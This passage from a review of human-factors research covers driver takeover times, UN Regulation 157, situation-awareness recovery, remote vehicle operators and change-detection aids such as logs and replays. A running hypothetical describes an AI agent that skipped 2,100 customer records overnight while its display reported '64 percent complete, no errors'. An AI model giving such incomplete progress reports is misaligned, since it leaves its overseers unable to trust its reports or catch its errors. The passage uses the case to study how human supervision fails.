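Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and went further, arguing that no fixed time budget can suit all drivers and situations. They propose that the car should predict how long this particular driver will need and then add a buffer:

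time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Across ten studies that recommended a time budget, the average buffer was 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. By this estimate, drivers need more than twice as long after their first input as before it.

The six-second average is a weak basis for design, however. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the average may mainly reflect which budgets the researchers happened to try. Liang and colleagues also propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that outcomes worsen again when the budget becomes very long, partly because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. At least one study they cite suggests otherwise, since its elderly participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

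In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues also question how well simulator times carry over to real cars. They compare the average of 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real vehicles. Those drivers were probably watching the road to test the cars, so the difference may have more to do with their attention than with the simulator.

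### Does a longer absence make it worse?

Zhang and colleagues could not include the duration of automated driving in their analysis because many papers did not report it. Only a few experiments have varied it, and their results conflict.

In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues, 2019), 30 people watched a film of their choice in a moving simulator during three periods of automated driving, which lasted ten minutes, then an hour, then ten minutes. After the hour, drivers reacted about half a second more slowly, swerved more sharply and were drowsier. Practice should have made the second takeover faster than the first, so the effect of the hour may have been somewhat larger than measured.

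Portron and colleagues tested whether performance declines steadily with time. They divided 51 students into groups that watched the film *Aquaman* for 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes while the car drove itself at 113 km/h. Then the takeover request sounded and the car ahead braked hard, which left 8.3 seconds until a collision. Each student did this twice, with a ten-minute break in between.

In a track experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues compared 4.5 minutes of automation with 14 minutes. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while a hidden driver in the back seat steered the car, so that it seemed to drive itself. After taking over, the employees had to steer between traffic cones, as in a road-work zone.

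The longest drives were in *From partial and high automation to manual driving* (Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues, 2018), where 64 people rode in a moving simulator for one or two hours with their own smartphones.

| Study | Time in automation | Mean takeover time | Driving after the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipkorn and colleagues | 4.5 or 14 min | 2.91 and 3.53 s | No clear effect of duration |
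| Portron and colleagues, first drive | 5, 15, 45 or 60 min | 3.21, 3.47, 4.07 and 4.51 s | No steady decline |
| Bourrelly and colleagues | 10 or 60 min | About 0.5 s longer after 60 min | Sharper swerves after 60 min |
| Naujoks and colleagues | 1 or 2 h | No effect of duration | No effect of duration |

Portron and colleagues concluded that duration was not the main influence on takeover performance and that the two were not linearly related. Their takeover times rose with each increase in duration, but the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. With 12 or 13 people in each group, only a large effect would have been significant. When the researchers pooled the groups, drivers who had been away for more than 30 minutes took significantly longer to take over on the first drive (4.33 seconds) than the others (3.35 seconds).

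The crashes fit the conclusion better. On the first drive, about 15 percent of the students crashed after 5 minutes of automated driving, none after 15, 23 percent after 45 and 8 percent after 60. Portron and colleagues suggest that limiting automated driving to periods of 15 to 30 minutes might be sensible, but the absence of crashes in the 15-minute group is weak evidence for this because the group had only 13 people.

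Drowsiness explains part of the disagreement. Raters who watched the videos found that the students became drowsier the longer the car drove itself. But extreme drowsiness accounted for only two of the crashes, and one of those came after five minutes. The other students who crashed were absorbed in the film and did not react to the request. In another experiment that Portron and colleagues describe, some drivers who had slept less than five hours took longer to switch off the automation than drivers at the end of a long drive. The driver's state when the request comes seems to matter more than how long the car has been driving itself, though long drives give people more time to doze off.

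What people do while the car drives also matters. The participants in the study by Naujoks and colleagues could read, use social media or do anything else on their phones, which may have kept them more alert than a film would. Portron and colleagues suspect that the scene on the screen also made a difference, because the group without crashes was watching fights. But the 45-minute group was also watching fights on its second drive, when it had the highest crash rate, at 31 percent.

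By the second drive, repetition had shrunk the gap between long and short absences to about half a second, which was no longer significant. The students also swerved sooner and braked less. But they did not crash less often, so experience seems to have helped only those who noticed the request.

The track study differed from the others mainly in how much warning it gave. The request to take over came five to seven seconds before the cones were visible, whereas in the film experiment the car ahead began to brake as soon as the alarm sounded. The track drivers were traveling at 60 to 70 km/h and had practiced the cone zone beforehand. Nearly all of them had their hands on the wheel and the automation off before the cones came into view. None crashed, and they began steering no later than when they had driven manually throughout.

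Much of the delay on the track also came from trouble switching off the automation, which required drivers to hold two buttons for 0.6 seconds. After the longer period, four of the 17 drivers let go too early and had to try again, but nobody did after the shorter one. Without those four, the average after the longer period falls from 3.53 to 3.12 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues think the drivers had forgotten how the buttons worked or were too immersed in the game to remember. The engineer could have similar trouble if she last stopped an agent three months ago.

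Up to an hour of automated driving probably adds between half a second and a second to an unpracticed takeover, and good warning can make the delay harmless. Nothing suggests that the delay keeps growing at a constant rate. Pipkorn and colleagues found an extra half second for 9.5 more minutes of automated driving, and Bourrelly and colleagues found about the same increase for 50 more minutes. Extending these rates to twelve hours would give delays of about 39 and 7 seconds, respectively, and there is no reason to believe either figure. The longest absence in any of these experiments was two hours, which the drivers spent in their seats.

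### Ten seconds in the rules

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for conditionally automated cars, covering systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the original version took effect in January 2021 and applied to highways at speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes.

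The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum risk maneuver, in which it slows down and stops. If there is a severe failure, it may begin the maneuver sooner. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 meters in ten seconds.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, and longer than the 7 to 8 seconds in which 90 percent of the distracted drivers in the study by Kuehn and colleagues switched off the automation. But the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers took more than ten seconds to take over, and distracted drivers needed 12 to 15 seconds before they had glanced at the mirror and the speedometer.

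Missing the rule's deadline is less dangerous than these comparisons suggest, because the car then begins a minimum risk maneuver to bring itself to a stop. In the film experiment, drivers who missed the deadline hit the car ahead, because Portron and colleagues had deliberately left out automatic braking. The maneuver is close to what Bainbridge called for, a reliable automatic response when people have only seconds to act. The engineer's agent has no such fallback and will keep going if she does nothing.

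The regulation also deals with one of the distractions that slow drivers down. The United Nations explains in the introduction that built-in screens the driver is using for something other than driving must switch off as soon as the car issues a transition demand. This would have stopped the film for the students in the simulator. But the rule does not cover handheld phones, and the meta-analysis found that distraction delayed drivers most when they were holding a device.

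Carmakers began offering conditional automation soon after the first version of the rules. Honda announced in March 2021 that it would start selling a Legend with such a system, and Mercedes-Benz was presenting its Drive Pilot by 2022. Cars with partial automation fall under separate United Nations rules for driver assistance. The difference matters to a driver looking at a phone, because only conditional automation has to give the driver time to take back control.

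Cars can give far less warning than ten seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The warnings came on average 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left their lanes, less than the shortest mean takeover time in the meta-analysis. A driver who relied on those warnings would almost certainly have been too late. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that how much time is enough was still an open question, even for Level 3.

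### Whether the driver understood

Takeover time measures when a driver acts but not what the driver knows at that moment, so a driver can take over quickly with poor awareness of the situation. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which distracted drivers took over within a seven-second budget but had low situation awareness. Some of the students in the film experiment braked hard as soon as they noticed the request, then waited before they changed lanes. Their takeover times were short, but they seem to have still been working out the situation after they braked.

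Pipkorn and colleagues point out that a long takeover time need not lead to worse driving, as long as a quick and suitable response follows. A driver who looks at the traffic for four seconds before switching off the automation may be safer than one who switches it off after two seconds and only then looks up.

The measure works as well as it does in cars because a driver who acts without understanding the situation often swerves, brakes hard or hits something within seconds. A check-in provides no such early sign of misunderstanding. The engineer could open her laptop, read "64 percent complete, no errors" and click "continue" within four seconds, and nothing would go visibly wrong until the afternoon.

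## How long it takes to understand an unfamiliar scene

Drivers usually act within about three seconds of hearing a takeover request, but at that point they know little about the traffic around them. Researchers have measured how fast this knowledge builds up by showing people a scene for a fixed time, taking it away and testing what they know. People need from a few seconds to more than twenty, depending on what they need to know. These times apply to scenes in which everything relevant is in view.

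### Rebuilding a road from memory

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane highway, seen from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars, some ahead and some in the mirrors. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than, faster than, or as fast as their own. Each person did this 24 times. The researchers discarded two people's results because they had kept track of the cars on their fingers.

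After 3 seconds, people knew which lanes the cars were in about as well as they ever would. Their counts of the cars improved until about 7 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' positions until about 12. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, so the experiment doesn't show when they would stop improving.

Viewers probably work out speed last because they can't judge it from a single glance. They have to find a car first and then watch it long enough to see the gap change. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Early in a clip, people divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors, but after about seven seconds they looked mostly at the road and switched to the mirrors less often. Drivers also need to know speed for projection, the third level of situation awareness. Someone who knows a car is behind them in the left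 lane, but not that it is closing fast, may pull out in front of it.

In a pilot study, seven people stopped the clips as soon as they felt it would be safe to take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and nobody wanted less than three. But people's feeling that they have had enough time does not reliably show what they know. In the main experiment, participants who said they had too little time did not make significantly larger errors than the others.

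Lu and colleagues suspect real drivers would need more time than their participants did. The participants came from an engineering university, where people tend to have good spatial skills. They were not drowsy or busy with a phone, they knew a test was coming, and the cars in the clips never braked or changed lanes. On the other hand, participants had to place every car, including some behind that a driver could safely ignore, and they may have forgotten part of the scene while they were still placing cars. The errors also varied considerably between traffic situations, so the researchers declined to recommend a single warning time.

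### An exponential curve

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, turned the idea of gradually growing awareness into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

*S* = *A* · *r* · (1 − *e*^(−*B* · *r* · *t*))

Here *S* is the driver's awareness *t* seconds after the warning, and *A* and *B* are constants fitted to data. The ratio *r* is the greatest visual effort the driver can make, divided by the effort needed to absorb the whole scene. Awareness rises quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches a maximum of *A* · *r*. A busier scene has a smaller *r*, so the maximum is lower and awareness approaches it more slowly.

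The researchers checked the shape of the curve against the highway clips, using the error in the number of cars as a fraction of the true number. Error falls as awareness rises, so these curves slope downward:

- Four cars: error = 0.2611*e*^(−0.8235*t*) + 0.01807
- Six cars: error = 0.1475*e*^(−0.3280*t*) + 0.07214

For four cars after one second, *e*^(−0.8235) is about 0.439. The error is then 0.2611 × 0.439 + 0.01807, or about 0.133, meaning people miscounted by about 13.3 percent on average.

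| Viewing time | Error with four cars | Error with six cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 13.3% (0.53 cars) | 17.8% (1.07 cars) |
| 7 s | 1.9% (0.08 cars) | 8.7% (0.52 cars) |
| 20 s | 1.8% (0.07 cars) | 7.2% (0.43 cars) |

The first term in each formula is the part of the error that more time can remove. It halves every 0.8 seconds with four cars and every 2.1 seconds with six. After seven seconds, more time barely helps someone watching four cars, while someone watching six is still improving slightly. The second term is the error that remains however long the person looks, and it is four times as large with six cars. If this pattern holds more widely, extra time cannot fully make up for having too much in the scene.

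There are two reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Each curve has three values fitted to only six clip lengths, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. The count is also easy to guess, because the answer is always four or six. Someone who said "five" every time without looking at the screen would be wrong by 25 percent with four cars and 17 percent with six. After one second of looking at the busier road, participants did no better than that.

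The formula has weaker support than the general shape. If *A* and *B* were the same for both roads, the busier road should reduce the speed of learning and the total amount learned by the same factor. In the fitted curves, the speed differs by a factor of 2.5 and the total drop in error by a factor of 1.8. Lu and colleagues leave open whether a power function would describe the process better than an exponential one.

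The model also treats the density of information in the scene as constant. In the clips, every car stayed visible except while passing through the blind spot. The model therefore applies only to scenes that are fully visible when the person returns, and it has no term for facts that are out of sight.

### Seeing what might happen next

Hazard anticipation is a harder test of understanding than counting cars, because it measures whether drivers look toward a danger that has not appeared yet, which researchers call a latent hazard. For example, a van parked beside a crosswalk could hide a pedestrian. A driver who checks the gap in front of the van has probably understood this risk, though a glance alone does not prove it.

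*Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) discusses a simulator experiment by Samuel and colleagues in which drivers worked on a task inside a self-driving car for a minute or more without looking up. A tone then sounded 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, signalling them to take over. Drivers who had been in control the whole time detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than those who had four seconds' warning. Returning drivers needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who had never given up control.

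In the second experiment, by Vlakveld and colleagues, 50 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove, and received a takeover request as they approached each of eight latent hazards. Those with four seconds to resume driving looked at 29 percent of the hazards on average, and those with six seconds looked at 47 percent. Both groups had been playing the game, so the comparison does not show how many of these hazards an attentive driver would have looked at.

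Drivers take over the steering in about three seconds on average, but they need eight seconds to foresee trouble as well as usual. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 140 meters in the five seconds between. The two figures come from different experiments, so the gap is approximate. The ten seconds that United Nations rules guarantee would be long enough, provided that eight seconds is also enough after an hour of watching a film, which neither experiment tested.

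A visible hazard could make a scene easier or harder for a returning driver to understand. Chess experts remember positions from real games better than random ones, so a hazard that gives meaning to the scene might make the rest easier to take in. It might also take up all of the driver's attention, as a gun does with witnesses to a crime. To test this, Lu and colleagues repeated the clip experiment with 32 people and put a stationary car in the driver's own lane in some of the clips. After each clip, participants chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene.

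The hazard made little difference to how well participants rebuilt the scene, except in the one-second clips, where they placed the cars less accurately. In those clips, people looked at the hazard ahead, and only 10 percent were looking in the rear-view mirror at the end, compared with 48 percent when there was no hazard.

Participants' decisions were often better than their knowledge of the scene. In clips where a car blocked the left lane and the right lane was free, they correctly chose to swerve right in 90 of 126 answers, but in 31 percent of those 90 they then omitted the car in the left lane. Participants who decided more accurately were no better at counting or placing the cars, although they tended to judge speeds better.

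Some participants may have used the information and then forgotten it, since they made the decision and rated the danger before they rebuilt the scene. Others may have guessed, or noticed only that the right lane was free. A correct decision is weak evidence that the person understood the situation. The result is also mildly encouraging for supervisors with little time, because it suggests that people can choose well among a few options without a complete picture, as long as they see the part on which the choice depends.

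### Dropping in from a control room

A remote operator helps automated vehicles that cannot continue on their own, working from a control center. The operator sometimes drives the vehicle over a video link but more often tells it what to do next. This job resembles the engineer's more than a driver's job does. The operator has no memory of the trip and sees only what the cameras send. When the operator is advising rather than driving, the vehicle has normally already stopped.

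For *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) filmed 360-degree video from the roof of a parked car in places where an automated car might get stuck, such as roadworks, dead ends and closed gates. Fifty-two licensed drivers watched 30 of the clips on a monitor, using a mouse to turn the view, and 30 in a virtual-reality headset, turning their heads. For each clip, they decided whether the car should continue, go left, go right or reverse.

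People took 5.81 seconds on average to decide when using the monitor and were right about 92 percent of the time, compared with 4.65 seconds and about 96 percent with the headset. Decisions took between 2 and 12 seconds, depending on the scene and the display. Dead ends and closed gates took longer than roadworks where a worker was waving the car through. Decisions to reverse were also slow, perhaps because people had to rule out the other three directions first.

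These times are surprisingly short for people who had never seen the place before, but the task left out much of what makes the job difficult. The participants knew that the car was already facing the direction it would ideally travel, so they did not have to work out its destination. The research team also dropped 22 of the original 90 clips because the right answer was debatable, though such situations are presumably among those in which a real vehicle would request help. Mutzenich expects remote operators to need longer than a driver in the car would, but the experiment did not test this because no participants sat in a car.

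The headset made people feel more present in the scene, but many found it very uncomfortable, and Mutzenich recommends it only for short periods. In an online experiment, adding a rear-view picture to the front camera's view lowered people's scores on questions about the scene, and adding sound made no difference. But none of the questions was about anything behind the car, so the best strategy was to ignore the rear view. However, five people who moved pallets by remote control in a real warehouse needed sound.

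Remote operators also face a risk that drivers in a car do not, because their video can be delayed. In the warehouse study, the main camera's picture fell three to four seconds behind, and the operator kept driving toward the storage racks without noticing that the other cameras showed the racks getting closer. Mutzenich warns that such a delay could cause a crash if the vehicle has no automatic collision protection. Remote operators therefore need to know how old the picture is.

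The most favorable results come from a German experiment with trained participants. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human‑centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, built a control desk with seven screens and tested it with 34 people who had the kind of technical qualification that German law requires for the job. The simulated vehicles requested help in three situations. One had stopped at a puddle because it could not determine whether the buildings reflected in the water were obstacles, another was stuck behind a parked vehicle, and a third had reached a closed road.

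Participants took about 6 to 8 seconds on average to accept a request and another 29 to 54 seconds to resolve it. Clearing the vehicle to drive through the puddle was quicker than drawing a path around the parked vehicle or choosing a new route. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the number of steps on the screen, so these times include using the controls as well as understanding the scene.

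Participants also coped when they had to do a memory task at the same time, comparing each digit they heard with an earlier one. They did not resolve requests significantly more slowly with the harder version of this task than with no memory task, but their ratings of their own situation awareness fell from about 7.6 to 6.0 on a scale from −5 to 13. Schrank and colleagues concluded that awareness was sufficient even under the extra load.

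That conclusion seems fair for routine requests. But the experiment timed the participants' responses without scoring whether their decisions were right, and self-ratings are weak evidence of awareness. The experimenter had also guided everyone through all three situations beforehand, so they already knew the obstacle was a puddle. Trained people can deal with a familiar kind of request in about a minute or less, but it is still unknown how long they would need for a situation they hadn't rehearsed.

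German law also makes the remote assistant's job easier. The vehicle must stop safely on its own before the assistant steps in, and its safety must not depend on how fast the assistant responds. Bainbridge set much the same condition for relying on operators to shut down a process plant.

The display can shorten the time needed to understand a scene. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues had 37 people assist a vehicle at a busy city intersection, using the driver's view, a view from directly overhead, or one from above and behind the vehicle. The view affected how long people took to decide, but the most suitable one depended on the scenario. Highlighting other road users on the video helped make up for fog. In an earlier experiment by the same group, drawing boxes around the relevant road users improved participants'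 situation awareness and led to fewer collisions when they cleared a vehicle to turn left.

The boxes save time by showing the operator where to look. However, they rely on the vehicle's own sensors, and a vehicle may request help because it cannot interpret their data. The vehicle at the puddle, for example, might have drawn a box around a reflection. An operator who has learned to look for boxes might also overlook a pedestrian without one, although the published results do not show whether this happens.

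### The present scene and how it came about

These experiments dealt almost entirely with people's understanding of the present scene. Viewers of the highway clips had no earlier knowledge of the road that could fade or mislead them, so the length of an absence played no part. The results are therefore easier to apply to long absences than takeover times are. Someone who returns after twelve hours, rested and undistracted, to a scene that is fully in view should need about as long to understand it as someone who has never seen it.

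People can often make the right decision in traffic from the current scene alone. A driver does not need to know why the truck ahead has stopped, and a remote assistant who sees a closed road can choose another route without knowing where the vehicle has been for the past hour. But sometimes the right decision depends on what happened earlier. The German researchers mention an accident in which a robotaxi hit a pedestrian and dragged them several meters. If an assistant connected just after such a collision and the front camera showed an empty road, letting the car drive on would look correct but could kill the pedestrian. A few seconds of earlier video would change the assistant's decision, while looking at the live picture for longer would not.

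The vehicle's purpose can be just as hard to see, and Mutzenich points out that remote operators may have to work it out from scratch. Participants in the experiments received at least part of this information in advance, either from their instructions or from a request that named the problem and suggested a remedy. An engineer who assigned the task knows what the agent was supposed to do but may not know how it interpreted her instructions.

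Viewers of the highway clips took longest to learn relative speed because it depends on change over time, but they could learn it by watching for another ten seconds. The engineer cannot learn what happened overnight by watching her screen, because the agent skipped the old records hours ago. She can read "64 percent complete, no errors" in two seconds, and after that she learns nothing more. The error curve for four cars levels off near zero because those viewers had seen almost everything that mattered. The engineer stops learning while she still knows nothing about 2,100 missing customers, though she may feel as well informed as those viewers did.

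## Finding out what changed during the absence

The engineer can understand everything on her screen at 7:50 and still not know how it differs from the night before. To notice a change, she has to compare the present with the past, but most displays show only the present, so the past has to come from memory or a record. Most of the evidence about which records help comes from experiments in which people watched a simulated map, turned away for up to two minutes and then had to find out what they had missed.

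### Change blindness

In a typical laboratory test, people look at two pictures of a scene that differ in one prominent element. If the second picture directly replaces the first, the change causes a flicker that catches the eye. If a blank screen separates the two, even briefly, there is no flicker, and people may need a long time to find the difference. Psychologists call this difficulty change blindness. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, treat the blank screen as a small interruption. They point out that people in the laboratory can switch back and forth between the pictures, while an operator who has been away sees only the second.

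One explanation for missed changes is that people store few details of a scene beyond those they need at the moment, so they have little to compare the present with. Moving objects make the comparison harder. To tell that an aircraft has turned, an operator must know which symbol on the map is the one they saw earlier. After a short gap, the nearest similar symbol is a good guess. Matching symbols correctly may be nearly impossible after a longer gap if the map is full of similar ones.

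People also overrate their ability to spot changes. In an experiment reported in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005), undergraduates watched 13 or 40 aircraft and sometimes turned away for a minute of mental arithmetic. Those with only a map of the current situation correctly identified 34 percent of the critical changes. Their confidence that they could do the task fell by 26 percent after they tried it.

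A returning supervisor who understands the current map perfectly can still lack information needed to choose the best action. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) describes a simulation in which a dangerous area appeared on a drone's route while the operator was away. When the operator came back, the map showed where the area was, and a detour on either side would have avoided it. The northern detour was better because the area had been drifting south during the interruption, but the operator could not tell this from its current position.

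The engineer has the same problem, even though nothing on her screen moves. A customer table looks much the same with 2,100 rows missing, and she never memorized the rows.

### Four stages of recovery

St. John and Smallman divide situation awareness recovery, the process of rebuilding awareness after an absence or interruption, into four stages, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

| Stage | What the person does | Typical errors |
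|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Picks a good moment to leave and sets reminders | Leaving unprepared, or letting something trivial cause the interruption |
| Reorientation | Recalls the goal and how far the work had got | Forgetting the goal, or picking up the task slowly |
| Change detection | Finds out what changed in the meantime | Missing changes, or finding them late |
| Assimilation and response | Works out what the changes mean and what to do | Failing to understand a change, or failing to act on it |

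Most earlier research dealt with reorientation, which the memory-for-goals model also describes. That was enough for tasks such as programming a video recorder, where nothing changes while the person is away. St. John and Smallman argue that researchers have neglected another stage, change detection, in work where the situation changes on its own.

The engineer would find reorientation easy, because she knows that she is moving customer records. She could have prepared better by noting the number of records in the old database before she left. She is most likely to fail at change detection. Even if she found the list of skipped records, she might not connect it with her instruction to delete the old database, which would be an error of assimilation.

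### Five displays for a busy airspace

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared several ways of helping people detect changes. Each of the 35 participants, recruited mostly through classified ads and local universities, used one of five displays. They played a warship operator watching about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios. They had to report every significant change by clicking on the aircraft and then on what had changed, such as its speed or altitude.

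Each scenario contained about 36 significant changes. Roughly half were aircraft crossing inward over one of three range rings around the ship. These were the easiest to infer afterward, since an aircraft just inside a ring had probably crossed it recently. A quarter of the changes were new aircraft, and the rest included sudden descents, increases in speed and turns toward the ship.

The screen went blank without warning five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for 120 seconds. Participants rated their workload until the map came back. One or two significant changes happened during each short interruption, and five or six during each long one.

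| Display | What it added to the map | Significant changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | Nothing | 60% |
| Replay | A button that replayed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | 60% |
| Marked replay | The same button, with red triangles on changed aircraft during the replay | Almost 80% |
| Markers | Red triangles that stayed on the map until the person reported the change | More than with marked replay |
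| Change log | A table listing the time, aircraft and type of each significant change | 100% |

People who had only the map missed up to 48 percent of the changes that happened during interruptions and 30 percent of those that happened while the map was in front of them.

With the change log, people reported changes 57 percent faster than with the map alone. This figure probably understates the benefit, because the researchers timed only correctly reported changes, and people with only the map presumably found the easier ones.

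The experiment also showed a resumption lag. Averaged over all five displays, people took 34 percent longer to report a change that happened during an interruption than one that happened while they were present, even excluding the time when the screen was blank. The average rose from 17 to 23 seconds with the map alone. It rose from 1 to 10 seconds with the log, probably because several changes had accumulated by the time the person came back. The students with the video recorder had needed only a second or two.

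People who used plain replay took 32 seconds on average to report a change that had occurred during an interruption, and they reported only half of those changes. When St. John and colleagues analyzed the ring crossings separately from the other changes, plain replay was significantly slower than every other display, including the map alone. The differences between displays were greatest for the less visible changes. A person who would overlook a descent at normal speed is unlikely to spot it at 20 times the speed, and they are not monitoring the current situation while they watch the replay.

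Yet people kept using the plain replay button, pressing it about 31 times in both the first scenario and the last, although each scenario had only five interruptions. St. John and colleagues attribute this to a naive faith in displays that look realistic. That may be part of the reason, but these participants had no other aid, so their persistence does not show that they would have preferred replay to a log.

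### Why the log worked

To report a change, participants had to find out which aircraft had changed and what it had done. The markers showed only which aircraft had changed. People who had them missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, because they often had to guess what a marked aircraft had done. The log gave both facts in one line, and people who used it reported obscure changes as quickly as ring crossings.

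The log also kept the map uncluttered. Clicking on a row circled the aircraft on the map and highlighted any other changes that aircraft had made, so people could see a change in context without searching for it. Smallman and St. John's earlier experiment suggests that linking the log to the map mattered. In that experiment, a plain list beside the map helped somewhat, but people still had to match its entries to the symbols themselves.

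For someone who has just returned, showing changes directly on the map can work better than listing them in a side table. In a simulated field mission, St. John and Smallman found that new messages were more useful when they appeared on the map than when people had to open them from a list. Clutter is a serious problem for someone who is busy monitoring, but a supervisor who has just returned for a check-in has little to do except catch up.

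The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters defined in advance which changes were significant, and the simulator logged all of those changes and nothing else. The experimenters scored participants against the same definitions, so a participant with the log mainly had to copy its entries. The experiment shows that people work through a short, correct list much better than they search a crowded map, but not that a computer can produce such a list in real work.

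Smallman and St. John deliberately left that question aside. They suggested asking operators for rules, such as a report whenever an aircraft descends below 10,000 feet. St. John and Smallman call such rules trip wires and think even simple ones would help, provided someone first studies the task carefully.

The engineer's screen counts errors, which warns her when they occur, but nobody set up a similar warning for skipped records because nobody expected the agent to skip any. A change log limited to problems people expected would have been empty in the morning, and she might have found that more reassuring than having no log.

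### The first minute back

Eye movements give some idea of what people do when they return without a list of what changed. In *Situation Awareness Recovery*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013) interrupted people who were watching videos of a supervisory control task, and others who were guiding vehicles to targets. After an interruption, people looked at more objects, each for less time, and were more likely to return to objects they had already looked at. They also took longer to resume. Gartenberg and colleagues think that people scan widely to make up for what they have forgotten, and that familiar objects remind them of their plans.

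Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) tracked recovery for longer in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*. In their study, 62 students defended a ship against aircraft in four-minute scenarios, half of which included a 24-second interruption. Students without a decision aid made their first click about 2.1 seconds after the display came back. But for the next 20 seconds they took longer over each decision than before the interruption, and their glances stayed unusually short for about 40 seconds. Hodgetts and colleagues conclude that full recovery can take up to a minute, so a resumption lag measured only to the first click leaves out most of the recovery period.

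Hodgetts and colleagues also suggest that people rebuild their understanding of the situation from what is now in front of them, and doubt that they recover mainly by remembering. The aircraft had moved during the interruption, and students without an aid first looked at the same part of the screen as before only about half the time, yet they recovered fastest.

The two accounts are compatible, since people can use old landmarks while they build a new picture of the situation. After a night away, though, supervisors have to rely almost entirely on rebuilding that picture.

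### When an aid gets in the way

Hodgetts and colleagues tested a change table modeled on the naval log and a timeline showing when each aircraft would reach the ship. Both aids made recovery worse. Students took about 2.6 seconds to make their first click with the table and 3.0 seconds with the timeline. Those with the table also reported more mental load and time pressure than those without an aid, although they spent only 5 percent of the first 40 seconds looking at it.

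The table listed every change, important or not, and Hodgetts and colleagues recommend filtering it. The students were also busier than the naval participants, who only had to report changes. The students had to classify aircraft, judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive and fire missiles.

To isolate the effect of the interruption itself, Hodgetts and colleagues made sure that no aircraft became hostile while the students were away, so the table contained little of importance when they returned. The experiment therefore measured how much attention a log takes, but largely excluded the benefit of learning about important changes from it. The result is still a useful warning, since many check-ins will follow a night in which nothing important happened, and the supervisor has to look at the log to find that out.

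Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tested an aid that put an arrow next to any reading that had risen or fallen significantly. Twenty-two students supervised a simulated system that uses thrusters to hold a ship in position. They monitored nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the target position. When an alarm sounded, they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship. In half of the scenarios, an unrelated task interrupted their monitoring for the two minutes before the alarm.

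| Before the alarm | Correct responses | Time to a correct response | Rated effort (0 to 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 49.6 |
| Watching, with arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 52.7 |
| Away, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 78.6 |
| Away, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67.3 |

For students who had been away, the arrows restored accuracy almost completely and made the task feel easier. But the arrows saved them only 2.5 seconds, a difference that was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test. Van der Kleij and colleagues use the four-stage model to explain the remaining delay, arguing that the arrows helped with change detection but not with reorientation. A simpler possible explanation is that students who had been watching could work out most of their answer before the alarm sounded, while the others could only start then.

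Students who had been watching gained nothing from the arrows, and some complained that the arrows were distracting. Van der Kleij and colleagues say that the aid raised these students' workload, but the increase was only about three points on a 150-point scale, and they did not report testing it separately. They ask whether such support should appear only when the operator needs it, which for a supervisor who only checks in would be every time.

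### Timelines for drone commanders

An event timeline is a compromise between a log and a replay. It shows important events as icons placed by time, and the user can click on an icon to see more. Scott and colleagues designed one because they thought the naval replay had failed partly because it didn't highlight events or let people choose which ones to watch. This criticism fits the plain replay better than the version that highlighted changes, which still did worse than the log.

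In one experiment, nine students supervised four drones and left the room six times for about two minutes. With a timeline, they detected 90 percent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 percent without one, but they did not recover significantly faster. Some could replay a stretch of time as an animation, while others could only jump to still pictures of each event. In complex situations, students with still pictures tended to recover faster, perhaps because they did not have to watch the time between events. With only three students per condition, these results are only suggestive. Several participants wanted fewer icons, and they based their decisions mainly on the icons for threats and targets.

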